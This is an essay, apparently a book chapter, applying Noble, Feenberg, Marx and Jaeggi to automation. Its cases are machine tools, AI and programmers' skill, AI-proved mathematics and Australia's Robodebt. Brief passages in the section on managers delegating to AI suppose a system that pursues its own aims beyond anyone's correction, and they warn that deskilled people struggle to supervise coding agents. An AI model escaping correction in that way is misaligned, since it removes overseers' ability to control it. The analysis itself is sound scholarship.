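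General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted an order worth millions of dollars for numerical control equipment. Decades later, Noble asked the company's engineers why. Earl Troup said that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". John Dutcher remembered that Bethlehem Steel had wanted an automatic grinder because its operators were deciding how many steel rolls to finish in a day. Orrin Livingston, who had helped invent record-playback, said, "Management liked numerical control better." Noble concludes that managers wanted to move programming off the shop floor, though he also gives weight to the Air Force's needs and engineers' enthusiasm for computers and fully automatic factories.

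Neither design was meant to protect workers. The inventors of record-playback also promised employers that they would need fewer machinists, and expected unskilled operators to run the machines once a tape existed. But each new part needed a new recording, so a workshop would always have needed some machinists. Noble reports a British study from 1968 in which machinists kept control of automated work, and their old pay scale, only where they programmed the machines by recording or similar manual methods. The study found only six record-playback machines, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened across an industry.

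### Control, cost or the Air Force

Historians disagreed about the book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that the labour historian David Brody accused Noble of dogmatism and pointed to a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but complained that Noble disregarded economic explanations in favour of social and political ones.

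Noble himself supplies much of the evidence for a more mundane explanation. General Electric's system was unfinished when customers saw it. It could introduce errors during both recording and playback, and it contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which worried people who had to keep a factory running. The company sold controls only to machine tool builders, who were reluctant to make their designs obsolete, and never approached the small workshops that might have wanted a cheap system. Other inventors of similar machines had too little money to get far.

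Military needs are a stronger rival explanation. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts that were too complex to cut by hand, and it could pay for the machines to make them. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of teaching notes on Noble's case, puts military spending on development at $62 million. With that much support, numerical control might have won even if no manager had cared about unions. The subsidy also kept the two designs from competing on equal terms, so numerical control's success doesn't show that it was cheaper for ordinary workshops.

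*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that the industries most exposed to computer-controlled machines did raise output per worker between 1970 and 2010, and that they cut production jobs. But nobody had developed record-playback to the same degree, so no study of those years can show whether it would have done as well.

It is also doubtful that numerical control always took skill away. Kuttner and Fallows debated this in the letters pages of the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool-making company in Michigan, wrote that the aerospace firms Noble had studied did separate programming from cutting, but that they owned fewer than a tenth of the machines in use. In small workshops the machines made the work more skilled. Fallows, a journalist who had praised Noble's history in a review, was also unconvinced that automation almost inevitably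 deskills workers. Some manufacturers designed machine controls for skilled workers. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* describes Specialmatic, a control system with keys and dials that let machinists program a machine on the shop floor.

Noble therefore proves part of his case. He can name a workable alternative and some people who disliked it because it left machinists in charge, which is more than most critics of technology manage. He has much weaker evidence that their dislike decided the outcome. The engineers were remembering events from about thirty years earlier, important Air Force records no longer existed when he began his research, and he says in a later preface that he wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement.

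### Feenberg's concepts

Record-playback and numerical control could both make most of the parts a factory needed. Feenberg would call the choice between them underdetermined, meaning that something other than engineering had to settle it. His other concepts describe what settled it and how that becomes part of a machine's design.

Feenberg begins with Marx's remark that when many people work together, someone has to coordinate them. In a capitalist firm, whoever coordinates the work can also choose machines that keep them in charge. Feenberg uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Managers have so much of it because a company needs no purpose beyond making money, so shareholders and boards usually leave them alone as long as they meet their financial targets. A school or hospital, by contrast, has to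 justify itself by teaching or healing people.

Operational autonomy belongs to one of three forms of control that Feenberg distinguishes:

- Under control from above, those in charge owe their subordinates no account of what they decide.
- Under control from below, the people who do the work choose the person who coordinates them, as the members of a cooperative may do.
- Under collegial control, people with complex skills keep much of their discretion and have a formal right to advise whoever coordinates them.

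Most real organisations mix different forms, and they can move from one to another. Feenberg's example is schools, which used to rely on teachers to judge how well pupils were doing. Once test scores and rankings measured success, administrators could use them to manage schools and had less need to consult teachers.

A technical code combines social demands and technical requirements in a standard design. In metalworking, companies required precision and many managers wanted control over the pace of work, and numerical control offered both. An engineer who learned the trade later could treat programming in the office as simply the way to run a machine tool, without knowing that anyone had wanted to do it differently.

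Such a design can favour one group even if nothing in it is unfair. Feenberg calls this formal bias. Suppose a company promotes whoever answers the most messages after six in the evening. The rule is the same for everyone, but it favours people without young children. Similarly, the punched numbers used in numerical control do not themselves favour managers over machinists, but numerical control strengthens managers in a large firm where programmers work in a separate office and report to management. The bias largely disappears in Kuttner's kind of workshop, where the same person might program the machine and cut the metal. Formal bias explains why Noble and Kuttner could both be right. It also makes Feenberg's theory harder to refute, because someone who finds no bias in the machine can always look for it in the surroundings.

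Feenberg argues that every technical object has a causal function and a social meaning, and that neither exists without the other. To make timber, someone fells a tree and strips off its branches and bark. But building rules and customs have already settled which trees are worth felling and how thick the boards should be. Feenberg used to call these two sides "primary" and "secondary", but dropped the terms when readers took them for successive stages.

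A control tape's causal function was to move a cutter, and its social meaning included whose job it was to make the tape. Both were worth fighting over. Noble writes that managers described programming for numerical control as an entirely new kind of work, and therefore not covered by union rules. That would have been harder to claim about record-playback, where programming meant machining a part.

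### Soviet factories and Habermas's objection

If design depends so much on who holds power, communist factories should have looked different from capitalist ones. But they looked much the same, and engineers in both systems gave good technical reasons for their choices. One could easily conclude that the only efficient way to run a factory is to have managers give orders.

Feenberg answers that the Soviet Union imported its machines and management methods from the West and so didn't reach the same design independently. Soviet use of Western machines therefore doesn't show that other machines wouldn't work.

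That is a good reply to the argument from similarity. But Feenberg traces control from above to early factory owners, who needed machines that would get work out of people with no stake in the business. Soviet managers may have had the same need.

Habermas made a more fundamental objection in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", a 1968 essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. He borrowed an idea from the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who thought that people had transferred the functions of their bodies to machines one after another. Tools and vehicles took over from hands and legs, engines from muscles, instruments from the senses, and finally computers from the brain. If that is right, technology extends what every human being does to survive. It belongs to the species rather than to capitalism, and a better society could not replace it with a more humane version.

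Marcuse had suggested that a liberated science might treat nature as a partner. Habermas thought this confused two kinds of action. People can treat one another as partners because they can talk and reach agreements. They can't do this with nature, so when they build a bridge they have to work out what will hold it up.

Feenberg replies that Habermas describes technology in the abstract, whereas every actual technology has a particular design. Tools in general may extend the body, but a workshop has to buy a particular lathe. Record-playback and numerical control both took over work from the machinist's hands and brain, but they left different people in charge of the result. Neither needed a new kind of science. Habermas's objection therefore works against Marcuse's vaguer hopes but not against Feenberg, who asks only for different designs. The machine tools do not show that a humane design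 was available, since record-playback would also have put machinists out of work.

### How programmers learn with AI

Programming is now going through a change like the one machinists faced. An AI model that writes code has learned from a vast amount of code that people wrote, so in a sense it is a recording of their skill. But it can also write programs that nobody has written before, whereas a General Electric tape could only repeat a part that a machinist had already made. This largely removes the constant need for new recordings, which would have protected some machinists. How much skill employers still need from programmers then depends on how often people have to understand, check and repair the model's code.

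Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers still acquire that understanding when AI helps them. They randomly split 52 participants, nearly all with at least four years' experience, into two equal groups. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. One group had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions, while the other had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

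The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz. If AI had no effect on learning, chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors themselves. The AI group was not clearly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. Anthropic, which sponsored the study, sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want these results.

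Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users at work and found six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
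| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored far higher. But the participants chose these patterns themselves, and the groups were very small. The two people who scored 86% may have been unusually curious. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the random assignment shows that AI lowered the average score, while the comparison of patterns is only descriptive.

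An hour spent learning one library is also weak evidence about effects over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the evidence does not yet show AI eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups, and the usage data available for millions of people record only what they do with skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin suspect that their result understates the problem, because they tested a chatbot and coding agents leave people even less to do.

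### What freelancers asked for

Noble's machinists never got to say what sort of automation they wanted. Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked 27 freelancers, eight of them developers or data specialists, what they wanted from AI tools in *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*. In spring 2024, the freelancers met online in small groups to criticise existing AI tools, imagine better ones and work out how to get from one to the other. They then refined their ideas in a shared chat for three months.

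They wanted "auxiliary AI", the study's term for AI that does calculations, tracks progress and answers routine questions but leaves creative and strategic decisions to people. A human coordinator would stop its suggestions from pulling the team off course. One participant, who builds cloud systems, admitted to putting every task to ChatGPT before thinking about it. Imteyaz and colleagues recommend "productive friction", deliberate pauses that make a team discuss a suggestion before accepting it. These pauses would encourage the habits associated with higher scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

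Imteyaz and colleagues draw on Marcuse to interpret these wishes as resistance to technical rationality. The interviews only partly support this interpretation. Several freelancers complained that AI gave generic answers and wasted their time, so they wanted it to be more efficient. Others had a commercial worry, that clients would turn down a proposal that sounded like ChatGPT. The study had no participants who were strongly sceptical of AI, and it recorded what people wanted without testing how they would work with it.

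People may not keep using a slower tool even if they asked for it. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced that only to about 25%.

### Do designs or costs decide how much skill remains?

Shen and Tamkin mention existing tools that help programmers learn, such as ChatGPT's study mode and the learning mode in Anthropic's coding tool. Unlike record-playback, this alternative is commercially available, which leaves the question of why a company would not use it.

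Costs can explain a good deal. Suppose a junior developer costs a company 100,000 a year and spends a fifth of that time on unfamiliar tools. If learning makes those tasks take 13% longer, equivalent to the extra two and a half minutes in the experiment, it costs about 2,600 a year. Suppose also that a developer who understands the code is 20 percentage points more likely to catch a fault that would cost 20,000. The learning is then worth 4,000, and the company should pay for it. But if there is a 50% chance that the developer will leave first and use the skill at a competitor, the expected benefit to the company falls to 2,000, which is less than the learning costs. The company will then prefer delegation, even though the industry as a whole would gain from the learning.

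Agents make learning relatively more expensive. If developers need only an eighth of the time to do the same tasks with an agent, doing them by hand in order to learn costs 17,500 a year instead of 2,600. No plausible change to a chat window would offset that difference. A company could still have its developers do one task in ten by hand, for about 1,750, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how much skill it preserves, which nobody has measured.

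An economist can explain all this without Feenberg, and would recommend subsidies for training or contracts that keep developers from leaving too soon. Feenberg's critical account adds something if companies choose badly even by their own financial standards. A manager who counts finished tasks will notice the 2,600 that learning costs but overlook the 4,000 it saves, because nobody records the faults that learning prevented. If managers keep using that count after seeing the full calculation, cost alone doesn't explain their choice. Feenberg would ask who benefits from counting tasks. Managers may, because a team whose output is easy to count is also easier for them to direct.

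Researchers could test this by adapting Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. The new experiment would instead tell half of the AI users that they would have to maintain the code for a month. If that half learned nearly as much as people without AI, much of the damage would come from how employers measure work, and companies could repair it while keeping the tool. If they learned no more than the AI users told to hurry, the critical account would add little to the economic one here.

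The agentic account doesn't explain why programmers lose skill, which can happen without anyone seeking power. But losing these skills would worsen the dangers the account describes, because people who never learned to find faults in code will struggle to supervise the agents that write it, including those that help build new AI systems.

Feenberg's remedy is to change who decides. Software teams are often fairly collegial, with experienced developers choosing the tools and reviewing one another's work. If they also chose how the company measured that work, they could insist on keeping some tasks for learning. But their interests are not the same as the public's, and they might protect their own skills while giving AI all the routine work, which beginners used to learn from.

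### When managers delegate their own decisions

So far the managers have kept their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make companies hand managers' decisions to AI too. Feenberg's theory divides an organisation into managers, who have operational autonomy, and subordinates, who live with the managers' decisions. If the invented company let an AI system assign the work, choose the tools and decide which developers to keep, it would be unclear who had operational autonomy.

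The concept combines the freedom to decide with a lack of accountability to the people affected. These used to go together, but delegation can take away the manager's freedom without giving the developers any more say. They may even have less, because they could at least argue with a manager who knew them.

Boards of directors have faced a similar question for a long time, since they leave most decisions to managers. A board keeps its power as long as it can judge the results, dismiss the manager and find another. The same test can show where operational autonomy goes when a manager delegates to AI:

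| The situation at the company | Who has operational autonomy |
|---|---|
| The manager understands the system's decisions and overrules some of them | The manager |
| The manager cannot judge single decisions but can change the system's targets or replace it | The manager, but only in the way a board has it |
| Nobody at the company can do the work any more, and switching to another system would be ruinous | The supplier, which can change the system for all its customers at once |
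| Neither the company nor the supplier can correct the system | The system, if it pursues aims of its own; otherwise nobody |

Feenberg's theory explains the first three situations well. In the third, the company resembles a Soviet factory with Western machinery, because its system comes with somebody else's priorities built in. The supplier's managers make technical decisions without answering to the company's managers, who have become subordinates themselves. An analyst who looked only for a power-hungry AI, or asked only whether the company still needed its staff, would miss this.

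The fourth situation is harder. If the system has aims of its own, the agentic account explains more. If it has none, the developers are controlled from above but no person exercises that control, which is the purest form of impersonal domination. But Feenberg uses operational autonomy to explain why machines are designed as they are. He argues that managers choose designs that keep them in charge, which can't explain a design that leaves no manager in charge.

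Managers' behaviour on the way there would also be a good test of Noble's argument. If they choose technology partly to protect their own position, they should automate their subordinates' decisions before their own, even where automating their own would save more. Suppose AI could save a company 50 by setting budgets and 30 by reviewing code, with the same risk of error. A company that cared only about cost would start with the budgets. If many companies started with the code, that would support Noble's explanation, provided researchers had ruled out simpler reasons, such as laws requiring a person to sign the accounts. If companies instead started with whatever saved the most, managers would be as exposed as the machinists were, and competition would explain the companies' choices better than the wish for control.

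Managers who want to avoid the third situation also have a reason to protect their subordinates' skills. Experienced developers could tell them when the system was wrong, and could keep the company running if it dropped the supplier. A manager who lets those skills disappear to make the workforce more obedient ends up losing control to the supplier.

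## Mathematicians whose theorems are proved by AI

University mathematicians have more freedom at work than machinists or junior programmers. They mostly choose their own problems, and few have a manager who cares how they prove a theorem. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved many of the theorems that mathematicians had hoped to prove themselves. Mathematicians chose their work largely because they loved it, so if the concept of alienation can explain anything about losing control to AI, it should do so here.

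### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. He did not publish a paper in English.

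Checking the proof took about a day. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed on 21 November, including a check with a second, independently written program. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed. They also posted a longer edition of 300,000 lines, meant for readers.

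Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the original fills more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read twenty pages a day would need 34 years to finish it. Rubinstein has started a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true well before they can explain why.

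*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's own account of his part. He saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified version of the problem and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* steps for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a thousand steps for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He also described the proof as the loss of a guiding light, but thought it was the start of something greater. He works for the company that sells Claude and so has a reason to praise it, but here the praise reduces his own share of the credit.

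### What young mathematicians said

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports an online survey that asked people at the start of their careers how they felt about such results. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October 2026 and drew 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students, and the rest were postdocs.

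Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. More than half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Of the 181 people who answered a question about AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves.

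The survey spread through mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Respondents were not asked to explain their answers about staying in academia. Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 results at once, and nobody knew then that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was coming. The written comments are more useful for studying alienation, because people describe in them what they think they are losing.

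### Marx's four aspects of alienation

In his 1844 manuscripts, Marx argued that wage labour alienates workers from what they make, the activity of making it, their human capacities and other people.

Marx's claim that the worker's product belongs to someone else fits theorems badly. An employer owns the weaver's cloth, but nobody owns a theorem, and anyone may download the Riemann proof. Mathematicians can still lose the sense that a result is theirs. One respondent who had published several proofs that AI discovered thought the papers were good for a CV but felt no pride in them.

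The AI model is a better candidate for Marx's alienated product. Nieto's *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* starts from Marx's view that people put their abilities into the things they make and recognise themselves in them. Nieto argues that language models embody the abilities of everyone whose writing went into them, and that under capitalism the models come to dominate those people. Mathematicians gave their proofs away, companies trained models on published research, and the models now compete with mathematicians. But the comparison with Marx's worker is imperfect, because a weaver's cloth helps to pay for the loom, while a model would have learned almost as much without any one mathematician's papers.

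Marx thought workers were alienated from their activity when they worked only because they had to and felt like themselves only outside work. Several comments come close to this. One person would rather leave than do the "maximum AI" version of mathematics. Another, whom professors had repeatedly asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". But others liked getting stuck less often, and one was relaxed about AI because discovering things personally had never been the main point: "I just wanted to know". People also differ in how much they are compelled to use AI. One student's adviser expects heavy use of it, while other people can refuse it if they accept the risk to their careers.

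The claim about human capacities depends on a theory of human nature. Marx believed that animals produce what they immediately need, while people also produce freely, with a plan and with a sense of beauty. He thought wage labour turns this ability into a mere means of staying alive. Pure mathematics is close to the free activity Marx had in mind, and some respondents feared losing their ability to do it. One reported that each time AI explained an argument in a paper, it became harder to work through the next one unaided. Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops, which someone can cross, sure of every plank, without touching the rock in the valley.

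However, most people never prove a theorem and are no less human for it. Proving may also not be the ability that matters most. If understanding matters more, AI may strengthen it, because a student can get a question answered at once instead of waiting for the next meeting with an adviser.

Marx argued that workers are alienated from other people because what they produce belongs to someone else, whose interests are opposed to theirs. The young mathematicians mostly describe rivalry among equals. One research group told a visiting student about a problem it was working on without AI, and the student then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Other respondents have stopped sharing unfinished work. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. A colleague announced Masullo's unfinished draft, about 900 pages long, hours after Alpöge's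 announcement. Trust has suffered, but mathematicians have always feared that someone else would prove their result first. AI makes this much more likely, and Marx's theory of ownership is not needed to explain it.

### Jaeggi's version without a fixed human nature

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi revised the concept in *Alienation* (2005) because she doubted that anyone could say what human beings essentially are. She defines alienation as a "relation of relationlessness", in which people remain bound up with their work, their roles or even their own wishes but cannot make them their own. Making something one's own involves engaging with it, identifying with it and being able to shape it, which people can do in very different ways of life. One of her examples is a professor who keeps working in a field that no longer means anything to him.

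Jaeggi's account explains why mathematicians react differently to the same technology. Someone who "just wanted to know" can make an AI proof their own by studying it, but someone who cared about finding the proof can't do this by reading one. Neither has to be wrong about human nature. On this account, help isn't always alienating. One respondent could not tell whether some ideas came from AI or from the discussion with it, but colleagues at a blackboard have the same difficulty with each other's ideas, and they rarely feel estranged from the result.

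Alienation describes disempowerment less well when people adapt. If a young mathematician gives up proving theorems, learns to explain AI proofs and comes to love it, then on Jaeggi's account the alienation has probably ended, since the new work is now fully this person's own. But an AI company may still decide which theorems there are to explain. The two concepts overlap, because Jaeggi counts being able to direct one's own life as part of not being alienated, though directing one's own life still gives a person little say over what happens to a whole field.

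### Alienation is not loss of control

Mathematicians have some meaningful control over how their field uses AI because they run their own conferences and choose their colleagues, much like staff under Feenberg's collegial control.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference on the mathematical side of computer science, used this power in 2026. Its programme committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that the committee's 99 members debated intensely and then voted for several experimental rules. Each author may now submit at most five papers, under their own name, and must agree to make them public.

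Authors who submit to STOC must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The call for papers allows authors to use AI if they disclose any substantive use, and allows reviewers to use it with the authors' consent.

Submissions rose despite the rules, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. The public list from STOC has 1,665, almost 17 for every committee member. The videos alone would take at least 555 hours to watch.

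A committee member might have won every vote on these rules and still no longer enjoy research. Such a person is alienated but has a share of control. The reverse also happens, and the table gives an example of each combination:

| | Has a say in how the field uses AI | Has little say |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels the work is their own** | A professor who enjoys working with AI and helps to write the rules | A student who is happy to learn any proof and doesn't mind who chose the problem |
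| **Feels the work is foreign** | A committee member who wins the vote but misses proving things by hand | A student who would rather avoid AI but uses it to keep up |

The student who uses AI reluctantly is based on a real respondent, who would "strictly abide by" a field-wide agreement on how much AI to use but feels forced to compete without one. AI companies face the same coordination problem. A common rule might reduce both the student's alienation and the loss of control, but it would not change how the work feels to the contented student. Measuring control by asking mathematicians whether they are happy would miss the contented student's loss of control and wrongly count the committee member as powerless.

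### Directing research without understanding it

Alienation might still lead to a loss of control later, most plausibly because mathematicians would come to understand less mathematics. To direct research, people have to judge which questions matter, which methods might work elsewhere and when a line of work is exhausted. Mathematicians learn to make these judgments largely by struggling with proofs. If AI gave them correct proofs that nobody understood, they would have to ask AI what to study next, with little basis for rejecting its answer.

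There are early signs of this. One respondent's project had stalled for weeks because of a fully AI-generated paper that bore directly on it. The respondent could not understand the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. Another respondent had missed a few obvious observations because AI had not suggested them, and wrote that when AI offers five ideas, it is hard to keep looking for a sixth. The STOC committee similarly worried that authors who do not understand their papers can't identify the natural next questions.

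But an AI proof need not stay obscure. Rubinstein finished a first draft of the guide to the Riemann proof a day after the announcement, and the next day added the simplest case, worked out in full. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, probably soon. If it does, mathematicians may be able to judge for themselves where the proof leads, even though Claude found much of it. In late November, however, Williams thought the proof was still too long and too rough to show whether its ideas would help in other areas.

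Even if mathematicians can understand each AI proof, they may not be able to keep up with all of them. Suppose they can absorb 400 difficult results a year and AI produces 700. After three years, they will be 900 results behind. This may not matter if only 50 a year affect what people should study next, since mathematicians can study those and leave the rest, but picking out the 50 takes judgment that they may be losing. AI could also explain proofs, as Rubinstein's guide already suggests. One respondent expected human understanding to decline even if AI could answer every mathematical question, because universities would then pay fewer people to study the subject.

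Chess shows that people can govern an activity in which machines far surpass them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs are much stronger than any human. Strong players often can't fully explain the moves these programs recommend. Players and organisers still decide how people compete, and they ban computer help during games. They can enforce the ban without losing what they value, because the point of a tournament is to see what people can do.

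Mathematicians could hold contests without AI, as chess players do, but they couldn't stop research from moving elsewhere, because governments and companies pay for mathematics partly for the results. The example of chess therefore makes it likely that mathematicians could preserve a human version of their activity, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could go on directing the subject.

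Researchers could test more directly whether understanding proofs helps mathematicians direct research. They might give a list of open problems to an AI system and to two groups of mathematicians, one that had studied the relevant AI proofs in depth and one that knew only their results. Each would choose the problems most likely to be fruitful. If the first group's choices turned out no better than the second's after five years, understanding would matter less for directing research than most mathematicians believe. If they turned out better than both the second group's and the AI system's, universities would have a practical reason to keep paying people to understand proofs.

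### Jobs, power and the counting of papers

Economic pressure can explain much of the distress without alienation. One respondent imagined a university choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and a $40,000-a-year postdoc. If administrators think the cheaper option is just as good, young mathematicians will lose their jobs and bargaining power, and then their influence over the field. But money doesn't explain everything, because the person who disliked "maximum AI" mathematics would rather not do it even if able to compete. A survey of tenured professors, whose jobs are fairly safe, would help separate economic worries from alienation. If they felt just as estranged, better job prospects alone would not solve the problem.

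The agentic account explains little here, because no AI sought power. Claude worked on the problem Alpöge wanted to solve. The AI companies have still gained influence, because they decide which problems their strongest models attempt and when to publish. One respondent objected to describing progress as a wave that simply happens to mathematicians, when people and companies are making specific decisions. If one company had by far the best model and kept it to itself, it could determine which parts of mathematics advanced, whether or not it intended to.

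The critical account directs attention to how universities judge mathematicians. Departments have long treated published theorems as evidence of understanding, which made sense when people had to understand a theorem to prove it. With AI, they no longer have to. A department that keeps counting papers will reward candidates who generate many papers but understand few of them, though nobody wants that result. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats the joke that "Deans can't read but they can count" and notes that this problem is older than AI.

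Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recommends a statement on hiring by a group of theory faculty. They ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for instance in a talk at the blackboard. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European funders and hiring committees already judge applicants on a few papers that the applicants choose. The proposed limit disadvantages the people most at risk, because someone with ten papers from before July 2026 can submit thirteen, while someone who started a doctorate that autumn can submit only three.

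Mathematicians reached this remedy without Marcuse or Feenberg, so it is weak evidence that critical theory was needed. Unlike the economic account, the critical account predicts that even with plenty of jobs, understanding will decline in departments that count papers but not in those that test for understanding. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing departments that follow the statement with similar ones that do not.

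How a department tests for understanding will matter too. Fortnow suggests AI could interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it. If the professors could not follow the interviews, they would have to trust an AI system to judge which candidates understood mathematics, and those candidates would go on to direct the field.

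## An automated welfare system: Australia's Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare claimants without a proper legal basis. Unlike the committee that runs STOC, which could vote on how its conference handled AI, welfare claimants rarely get a vote on how the government checks their claims. Robodebt involved no advanced AI, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. It shows how people can lose control to an automated system while the state still depends on its citizens.

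According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It later promised to refund that money and cancel the debts, and in 2021 it paid a further $112 million to settle a class action.

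In June 2026, the judge Jonathan Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that most eligible claimants can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which takes longer but may bring more. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

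The compensation has yet to be paid in full. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the date for payment, but Beach expected the last fixed payments in February 2027 and the last individual ones in July 2028. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that helped fund the litigation has appealed over its own payout.

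### How a correct total became a false debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. But employers often gave the tax office only an annual total. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had named and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200.

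| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to $5,720. This person reported every dollar correctly, and the tax office's total of $26,000 is also correct, so the only mistake is about when the money arrived.

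Averaging causes no error for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have caused none here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have spread the $26,000 over the right 13 fortnights. The errors therefore fell mainly on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

### Claimants had to disprove the debt

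A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compares Robodebt with earlier practice. Officials had long checked claimants' reports against tax records, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. An official read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay records.

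Under Robodebt, the mismatch alone was enough for the Department of Human Services to send the claimant a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If the claimant did not reply, or could not produce evidence that the department accepted, the system averaged the income and the department demanded repayment. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, whereas officials had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year.

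Claimants needed payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some claimants did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled employers to hand over the records.

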